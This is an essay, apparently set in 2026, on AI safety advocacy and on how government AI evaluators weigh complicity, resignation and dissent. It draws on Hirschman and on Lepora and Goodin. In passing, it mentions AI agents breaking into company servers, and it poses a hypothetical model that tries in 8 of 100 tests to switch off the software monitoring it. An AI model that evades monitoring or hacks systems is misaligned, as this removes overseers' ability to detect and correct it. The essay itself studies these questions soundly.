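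That may explain some of what the companies proposed, but it doesn't explain Coxon, who had left the industry and wanted a pause. It also doesn't easily explain why Hubinger would tell prospective investors that his employer had no plan for controlling its future products. A company that profits from a warning may still be right about the danger.

The Dossier, a partisan newsletter that had attacked the movement before, made the charge that matters most for muting. It claimed that advocates had "presented themselves as mere neutral experts" while quietly pursuing a political project. Anton Leicht had predicted that politicians would stop accepting safety advocates as neutral. But the newsletter accused them of hiding a plan to control the industry through approved companies and international regulators, not of hiding a fear of extinction. A group that had talked about extinction from the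 start would face the same accusation.

Other critics focused on money and personal ties. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, questioned whether groups issuing warnings were independent of Anthropic. In October The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, argued in *INVESTIGATION* that effective altruists, a network of people and donors who try to do the most good, had coordinated the campaign for a slowdown. Much of its evidence is old forum accounts, past jobs and donations, which show that people knew one another but not that they planned the alarm. Some connections are real. Anthropic funds Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, and Lieu and Obernolte have both accepted donations linked to the company. A safety group could answer this criticism by prominently disclosing its funders, without changing how plainly it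 talks about extinction.

The complaint that extinction talk distracts from present harms came mainly from the left. Lennard (2026) noted in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that the executives' warnings arrived just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, pointed out that armed forces already use AI to kill people. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among the public, but their experiments don't show whether it occurs among politicians, who have limited time for hearings and bills. Candor about extinction exposed groups to this complaint, which they would have avoided by talking only about present harms.

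### Whether muting caused the disbelief

Earlier muting probably didn't cause most of this disbelief, because audiences often didn't believe people who had never muted their warnings either. Nate Soares, one of the field's most open campaigners, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people often don't believe him when he says everyone could die. Dario Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent the year before, and critics still treated his company's warnings as a sales technique.

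Some people doubted the warning because of its content. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that the claim was not open to disproof, as scientific claims have to be. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thought an attempt to design and make a lethal virus would most likely fail at one of its many steps. Even an adviser who had been candid since 2023 would have to answer these objections.

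Inconsistency did hurt, however. The Dossier mocked Altman for advocating an international AI regulator, backing away from the idea and then returning to it. White House officials told the Journal they were frustrated by executives' mixed messages, including the new calls for a slowdown. The earlier belief calculation predicts roughly this reaction to someone who seems to adjust warnings to suit the moment. But Altman changed his position in public and runs a company, so his case is only a rough guide to how officials would treat an adviser who had kept quiet.

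Groups that left extinction risk out of their briefings may also have made September more of a shock than it needed to be. Axios described millions of people discovering that leading researchers routinely debate the odds of extinction. The debate was already public, since hundreds of people had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but most people hadn't heard about it, and these groups did nothing to change that.

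The late discovery may have helped Coxon. His words sounded like a confession from inside the industry, and he gave up a job to say them, which makes a warning harder to dismiss as empty talk. The Daily Wire tried to reduce this advantage by stressing how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. That was accurate, since he had left OpenAI only in July, but he had spent three years helping to build the systems he was warning about.

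Finding out whether muting warnings damages trust would require observing how officials who received reassuring briefings in 2025 respond when the same advisers warn of extinction in 2026. Those conversations are private, and the public quarrels over Altman and Amodei are weak evidence of how they go.

### How much the incidents did

A simpler explanation of the year is that incidents moved officials more than either strategy did. The Washington Post's September account of the safety movement's years at the margins, relayed in Reporter.gr's *AI*, describes how attention to Hubinger's warnings changed. In a 2022 talk, when he worked for a little-known nonprofit, he said he expected that an AI which believed it could kill us would simply do so. Few people noticed. Four years later he said something similar, and tens of millions saw it. By then AI agents had broken into company servers and caused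 a national security scramble in the White House. Hubinger had also become a team leader at one of the world's most valuable AI companies, so the added attention could be due to the incidents, his job, or both.

Mythos alarmed senior government officials in the spring, months before Coxon spoke. On 23 July, within days of the disclosure of the Hugging Face hack, Lieu introduced his kill switch bill and cited the hack as proof that the danger was "no longer theoretical". Bessent feared for the banks because of what a model could do to them, not because of an argument about superintelligence.

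Most of Congress, though, became alarmed only when an insider's plain warning followed incidents that made it easier to believe. Sanger and Volz report that until the week Coxon resigned, many lawmakers paid attention to AI only because their voters disliked data centers. By then, the hack had been widely known for seven weeks. Plain warnings alone had not been enough either. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over similar concerns, Congress reacted much less.

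This pattern gives some support to both candor and access. Someone had to state the danger plainly before most legislators would respond, which favors candor. But warning them years earlier had produced little visible action, and the groups couldn't have known when an incident would come. It also helped to have a proposal ready, which favors access, since many insiders are good at working on detailed legislation. Obernolte introduced an amended version of the FRONTIER Act on the same day that Lieu introduced his bill. The calculation about waiting treated the decisive moment as just a number. Something like that moment came in 2026, and the companies were better placed to use it than any safety group.

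Kokotajlo, who now runs an advocacy group and had counseled Coxon before he resigned, was disappointed with what followed. He complained that the companies' talk of safety was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" instead of using it to do something good.

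## How staff weighed complicity when advising or joining administrations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought it was helping to endanger everyone. He left before any of his equity vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so it is hard to accuse him of talking up the company's value. Someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction and works for an opportunity-first government can resign too, but she may be one of the few people there who test AI models for signs of danger. If she stays, she risks complicity, or moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by others.

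People disagree about whether governments do wrong by speeding up AI development. An official who thinks faster development will benefit everyone has no complicity to weigh. Complicity is a concern for people who believe their government is making extinction more likely but work for it anyway, usually because they hope to reduce the danger from inside.

### What makes a contribution worse

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2015) draw on experience of delivering emergency medicine in conflict zones, where aid workers may have to compromise with militias. They use "complicity" more narrowly than most people do. Their 2017 précis, *On complicity and compromise*, distinguishes it from joint wrongdoing, in which everyone who takes part bears full responsibility. They also exclude involvement that has no causal effect on the wrong, so an adviser whose memo nobody reads hasn't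 contributed to what the government did.

According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their book's framework, how much someone is to blame for contributing to a wrong depends partly on how bad the wrong is. It also depends on how responsible she is for her own part, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew it was wrong. The size of her contribution matters too, and it is larger if the wrongdoers couldn't have managed without her, if she helped to plan the wrong, or if nobody can undo what she did. She is more to blame if she shares the wrongdoers' purpose, but she can be to blame without sharing it.

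An official's blame for complicity is roughly the gravity of the wrong multiplied by her responsibility and her contribution, so if any of the three is zero, she isn't to blame. Suppose we score gravity from 0 to 1,000 and the other two from 0 to 1. A fully responsible official who contributes 0.001 to a wrong of gravity 1,000 scores 1, the same as one who is fully responsible and contributes 1 to a wrong of gravity 1. Nobody can measure these things, but the example shows why a minor job can trouble a person who fears extinction when it wouldn't trouble a colleague who worries about fraud.

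Lepora and Goodin allow that a blameworthy contribution to a wrong might still be the right choice if there is no other way to achieve some greater good. An evaluator could meet this demanding condition if the government alone can get early access to a model, but she would find it harder to meet if an independent institute would let her run the same tests.

### Why the threat to leave matters

The standard account of how people respond when an organization goes wrong is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman calls leaving "exit" and speaking up to change things "voice". The two can support each other, since a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might otherwise leave.

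An evaluator's threat to leave works only if officials believe it and would mind losing her. Suppose losing her would be four times as bad for them as doing what she asks. They should then give way if they think there is more than a 25 percent chance that she will leave if they refuse. But if they would rather not have her findings, they lose nothing when she leaves, and the threat may only speed up her departure.

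People who threaten to resign often have good reasons never to do it. An official who resigns over AI policy still has to live with its results, unlike a customer who stops buying a brand of car and no longer has to care how it is made. As the policy gets worse, the official may feel that the government needs her more. Hirschman also thinks that people who have given up a lot to join something put off admitting their doubts about it. He wrote this about immigrants to America, but it could apply just as well to a researcher who took a large pay cut to enter government.

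Hirschman also discusses the "extreme reluctance of Americans in public office to resign" in protest. According to a 1993 Los Angeles Times essay on dissenting officials, those who do resign often exchange friendly letters with their superiors and never mention their dissent. This protects their reputation as team players and lets them return to government later. The essay also calls it honorable to stay in the hope of softening a bad policy, and says many public servants do so.

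Leaving can also hurt the people who stay. Hirschman argues that voice, or objecting from within, becomes much less effective when an organization's most valuable members leave. If the evaluators who worry most about loss of control all resign, the next director will hear fewer objections.

### What each role involves

| Role | Likely contribution | Weight of a threat to leave | What she can say while serving | What she can say afterwards |
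|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside adviser | Usually small, but large if officials adopt her draft | Small, unless officials depend on her | Almost anything, though it may cost her access | The same, apart from confidences she promised to keep |
| Placed fellow | Depends on her office | Small, because her term ends soon anyway | What her host office permits | Her own views, but no official secrets |
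| Technical civil servant | Tests that other officials rely on | Large if officials value the tests | What her agency clears, plus lawful reports of wrongdoing | Her own views, but no official or company secrets |
| Political appointee | Often drafts the policy itself | Depends on how easily the president can replace her | The president's position | Her own views, but no official secrets |

A fellow is less free to resign in public protest than her short term suggests, because the office may respond by refusing to take anyone else from her program.

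American whistleblower law protects most federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, but not those who merely disagree with a policy. They must take classified evidence to an authorized recipient, not to a newspaper. The British Civil Service Code forbids staff to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave.

These rules mostly require officials to keep quiet rather than lie. An official's silence misleads people less than an independent adviser's, because a minister reading a safety group's memo expects to learn what the group thinks, while readers of a White House statement don't expect to learn its drafter's fears. An official can also stay silent in public while telling her superiors everything. To judge whether she held back her views, we would need to know what she told the people who could change the decision.

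### Dean Ball at the White House

Dean Ball has described his time in government in unusual detail. He joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025, led the drafting of the AI Action Plan and left in August after four months. His case provides a contrast because he largely agreed with the policy.

In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball says he "held the pen" for most of the process, so he decided what to do when agencies asked for conflicting changes. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, partly to avoid leaks and interference. Ball thinks the plan was good for the country, but anyone who thought it was a grave wrong would have to treat him as one of its principals, not merely an accomplice, because he designed much of it and shared its purpose.

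He also says that many of the roughly 10,000 public comments were helpful, but that a few, such as specific advice on powering data centers, were far more useful than the rest. He had done most of his research before he joined. A typical comment therefore probably made very little difference, though a few may have made a substantial one. This supports treating advisers' complicity as a matter of degree, and it also means most of them can't claim much credit.

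Ball published his reasons for leaving in Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself*. He denied having a policy disagreement or being pushed out. He left mainly because he doubted he was the best person to carry out the plan. He also thought he could do more for AI policy from outside, where he could write for the public again, and he and his wife were expecting their first child.

Friendly departure statements are weak evidence, because people who want to keep their contacts will write them whatever they think. Ball's is more believable than most because he gave similar professional reasons in long interviews and later showed he was willing to offend the administration. When the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, he called it a "death rattle of the old republic", as Gizmodo's *‘Corporate Murder’* reports. That dispute reached a crisis about six months after he left, so his criticism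 doesn't suggest that he was hiding a disagreement while he served.

Ball kept some opinions to himself while he worked for the White House. After leaving, he said he could now comment, and told Statecraft that he favored a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips that would keep most computing power in the United States. The plan doesn't contain this rule because the Commerce Department writes its own export controls.

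In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), Ball describes that restraint by saying that a White House staffer represents the president and not herself, which he calls "an absolute commitment". He particularly warns against staff who depart slightly from what the president said because they think they understand the issue better. An appointee who took the job to slow AI development quietly would be doing this. She would be less complicit because she didn't share the administration's purpose, but she would be deceiving the people she worked for.

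Someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction might not get a job in the Trump administration. Ball recalls that the personnel office asked him questions to check that he would be loyal and could predict the president's position on an issue, which he says every administration does. A person with that fear could honestly predict Trump's views but would struggle to promise to promote them faithfully. The screening therefore tends to keep out people who would feel complicit, so appointees' memoirs are a poor place to look for those people's reasoning.

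Ball says that anyone the White House asks to serve should find a way to say yes. He calls it the "most incredible honor and opportunity" of a person's life, and says an expert can have great influence because so few people are in the room. This is sensible advice for someone who supports the president's policy, but Ball's conditions matter more for someone who fears the policy will end in extinction. The most important is that she must be able to live with carrying out decisions she disagrees with.

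In a later essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he also describes how the job affects a person's judgment. People treat everything a staffer says as the words of "The White House", he writes, so that "You are no longer, exactly, a person." By the end of the first month he had at most five minutes for questions that deserved far longer. The work was mostly toil, but he found success rewarding, even "dopaminergic". Officials in that position can contribute to something harmful without having had time to understand it, and may find it hard to tell whether they are staying because they are useful or because they enjoy the job.

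Leaving doesn't seem to have damaged Ball's career. He went to a think tank, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* reports that he later announced he was joining OpenAI to build a team to shape the company's policy on frontier AI. Coxon's resignation was persuasive partly because it cost him money. Resigning is much weaker evidence of an official's sincerity when she can move to a well-paid job in the industry, even if she is just as sincere.

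### Departures from the testing center

Ball chose to leave, but officials can also lose their jobs before they have to decide whether to stay. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the hiring process, and thanked him for his willingness to serve. A Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, says instead that the White House abruptly asked him to resign a few days after he started.

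His replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, resigned in July after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Arvind Raman, who directs CAISI's parent institute, would take over as acting director. Shortly before Fall left, the White House launched a cybersecurity program called Gold Eagle without including CAISI, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. This may have contributed to his resignation, though nobody has shown that it did.

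| Event | Reason the person or government gave | Reason others suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Ball leaves the White House, August 2025 | Suited to writing the plan rather than carrying it out; more useful outside; family | None reported |
| Burns loses the CAISI job, April 2026 | Commerce wanted to go in a different direction | The administration's feud with Anthropic |
| CAISI stops publishing its assessments, June 2026 | None made public | National security officials wanted more control over testing |
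| Fall resigns, July 2026 | None disclosed | None established |

The Journal's reporter attributes the Anthropic explanation to what "some officials felt". Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* states it as fact, though those officials could not establish that. The explanation is plausible because the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic two months earlier. It would explain why the White House acted, but not why Burns wanted the job or what he would have refused to do in it.

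These events also provide little evidence about the staff below the directors. An evaluator who stayed at CAISI after "safety" was removed from its name may have agreed with the change, hoped to limit its effects or needed the salary. The same is true of staff at AISI in London. Ball is only one person, and he agreed with his government, so his account can't support a general claim about how officials who fear extinction weigh complicity.

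An official's threat to leave may have little effect, since the White House was willing to remove a director within days and went months without a permanent one. It had treated other experts in a similar way at the start of Trump's term. The Los Angeles Times' *White House sidelines 160 National Security Council staffers* (2025) reports that the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, sent home about 160 specialists on loan from other agencies while he reviewed their positions. He wanted staff who were "100% aligned with the president's agenda". Incoming officials had asked some civil servants how they voted. The Associated Press, which wrote the story, suggested that this could make newly arrived experts less willing to voice concerns. That is a reasonable guess, and it would apply equally to a fellow on a temporary placement.

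### The request to report to the White House

In November 2026 staff at the center, which had by then become CAISSI, faced a more specific choice. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former officials who stayed anonymous to protect current staff from repercussions.

Reuters had described a similar plan four weeks earlier, citing the news site The Information. In that account, carried in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, three senior officials would move to the White House and report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. The three officials may be the ones the Associated Press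 meant, but a formal move, unlike reporting informally to the White House, at least makes clear who is responsible for an instruction.

There is a good case for accepting the request. The White House makes the decisions, so a finding sent there directly may reach the right person sooner. Supporters also hope for more money for CAISI, which gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

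Critics fear that officials will change or hide findings to please technology companies. The Associated Press reported no cases of this, but outsiders would struggle to tell, because the center has published no assessments since Cairncross and others told it to stop in June. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, objects that treating model safety as a national security matter makes it easier to decide things in secret.

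The Trump administration had brought scientists under closer watch before. In June 2020 it sent two political appointees without public health backgrounds to the headquarters of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *White House appointees to CDC raise eyebrows* reports that they were sent to keep an eye on the director and his scientists, and that one began sitting in on scientific meetings. A month earlier, leaked documents had shown that the White House buried the agency's detailed guidelines for reopening communities. It wasn't clear how much the two appointees affected the agency's work. The episode shows that the worry about CAISSI is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the same thing is happening there.

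An evaluator can accept some parts of the arrangement and reject others. Suppose she tests a new model 100 times, and in 8 tests it tries to switch off the software that monitors it. The company plans to release the model in three weeks.

| What the White House might ask | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brief us as well as the Commerce Department | Accept | More people who can act will know |
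| Test for cyberattacks first | Accept, but list in writing what remains untested | Elected governments can set priorities, and the list stops anyone from assuming the model passed |
| Don't publish yet | Contest: ask who decided, why and until when | Attackers might exploit some findings, but a delay without an end is suppression |
| Leave the 8 tests out of the summary | Refuse | Readers would think the model behaved well |
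| Tell Congress that you found nothing | Refuse | It is a lie |

The options further down the table make her more complicit. Briefing one more office contributes to no wrong. But if she removes the 8 tests, officials may approve the release because they trust her work, which would make her contribution central. Her contribution may also be irreversible, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

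An informal request is harder to contest than a formal one because there may be no document to object to. Ball says the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records, strongly affects what federal employees say and don't say. Officials may therefore prefer to give delicate instructions in conversation. A staff member who receives one can write a short note of what the officials asked and send it to them for confirmation. Ball also says officials sometimes classify a discussion to limit who can attend, so the staff member may be shut out of the meeting where she would have objected.

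The State Department has a model for protecting staff who object. In April 1970, about 250 of its employees signed a statement against the bombing of Cambodia. President Nixon first wanted to "fire the sons of bitches", but the department resisted and they kept their jobs. According to AFSA, the professional association of American diplomats, this led to the Dissent Channel, which lets employees send objections in confidence to senior officials, who have to reply. A similar channel wouldn't have forced anyone to publish CAISSI's assessments, but a named official would have had to explain why they stopped. In August, Congress began asking the same question, which gave staff another lawful way to answer it truthfully.

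### Whether someone worse would take the job

An evaluator who wants to stay can argue that someone worse would replace her. She may be right, but the government might also appoint someone just as good or leave the job empty. At CAISI, an experienced science administrator succeeded Burns, and an acting director who already had another job succeeded Fall.

Suppose her work prevents 10 units of harm a year. If she left, there would be a 50 percent chance of an equally good successor, a 30 percent chance of one who prevents only 4 units, and a 20 percent chance of no successor. Without her, the expected harm prevented is 6.2 units (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4), so her staying prevents only 3.8 more. If her reputation also helps officials defend a reckless policy, and that causes 5 units of harm, she should apparently leave.

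But she has to make the same comparison for the harm. If her successor's reputation would also help officials defend the policy, doing 2 units of harm, then her staying adds only 3. That is less than 3.8, so she should stay. People who use the "someone worse" argument tend to count the good that would be lost without them, while their critics tend to assume that all the harm would stop if they left.

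The argument can justify holding a job, but it is a poor justification for a particular act, because an official could use it to excuse falsifying a report by saying her successor would have falsified it too. In Lepora and Goodin's framework, she has still contributed, even though being replaceable makes her contribution less essential.

The job's power also matters. Once Cairncross had stopped publication, neither Burns nor Fall could have published an assessment without defying him. An evaluator who worries about a worse successor should first check whether a better person in the same job could still do something useful.

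### Conditions for leaving

Officials who stay for good reasons can still end up accepting much more than they meant to. Suppose an evaluator values her position at 10 and counts each compromise as a loss of 2. Whenever she is asked for another, she compares 2 with 10 and agrees. After six compromises, she has lost 12 to keep something worth 10. She would have refused if asked for all six at the start, but each time she assumed it was the last.

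She can guard against this by writing down, before she starts, what would make her leave. She will probably judge more clearly then, before she has made friends in the office and come to enjoy the work. The conditions should describe events she can't easily reinterpret, such as "if someone changes my findings and I can't correct the record within a month." A condition like "if I lose my integrity" wouldn't help, because she can always persuade herself that she hasn't.

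CAISI's halt on publication shows why conditions for leaving need dates. In June, officials told the center to stop publishing while they put a new executive order into effect. The halt sounded temporary, but the center still wasn't publishing in November. An evaluator who had resolved to leave as soon as publication stopped would have left in June, although the center was still testing models and sharing results with other agencies. One who had resolved to leave if publication hadn't resumed within three months would have had to decide in September, when alarm about AI was at its height and Congress was already asking about the missing reports.

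Fixed conditions can also be wrong. Her tests might have just persuaded an official to delay a dangerous release, which she couldn't have predicted when she wrote the list. She could then allow herself to stay, provided she explains her reasons to someone outside the office who knows the conditions and doesn't benefit from her staying. She can do this without revealing anything secret.

Whether a staff member should tell her superiors the limits of what she will accept depends on how much they need her. Superiors who value her work may respect limits they know about, but others may replace her before she finds anything inconvenient. She can instead keep the full list private and object to each request as it comes.

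She also needs to decide what she will say when she leaves. The law may prevent her from revealing a test result, but it will usually let her say she disagreed with how the government handled her work. Fall, who headed the government's AI testing center, resigned without a public explanation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether he left over a danger, a dispute about authority or a personal matter.
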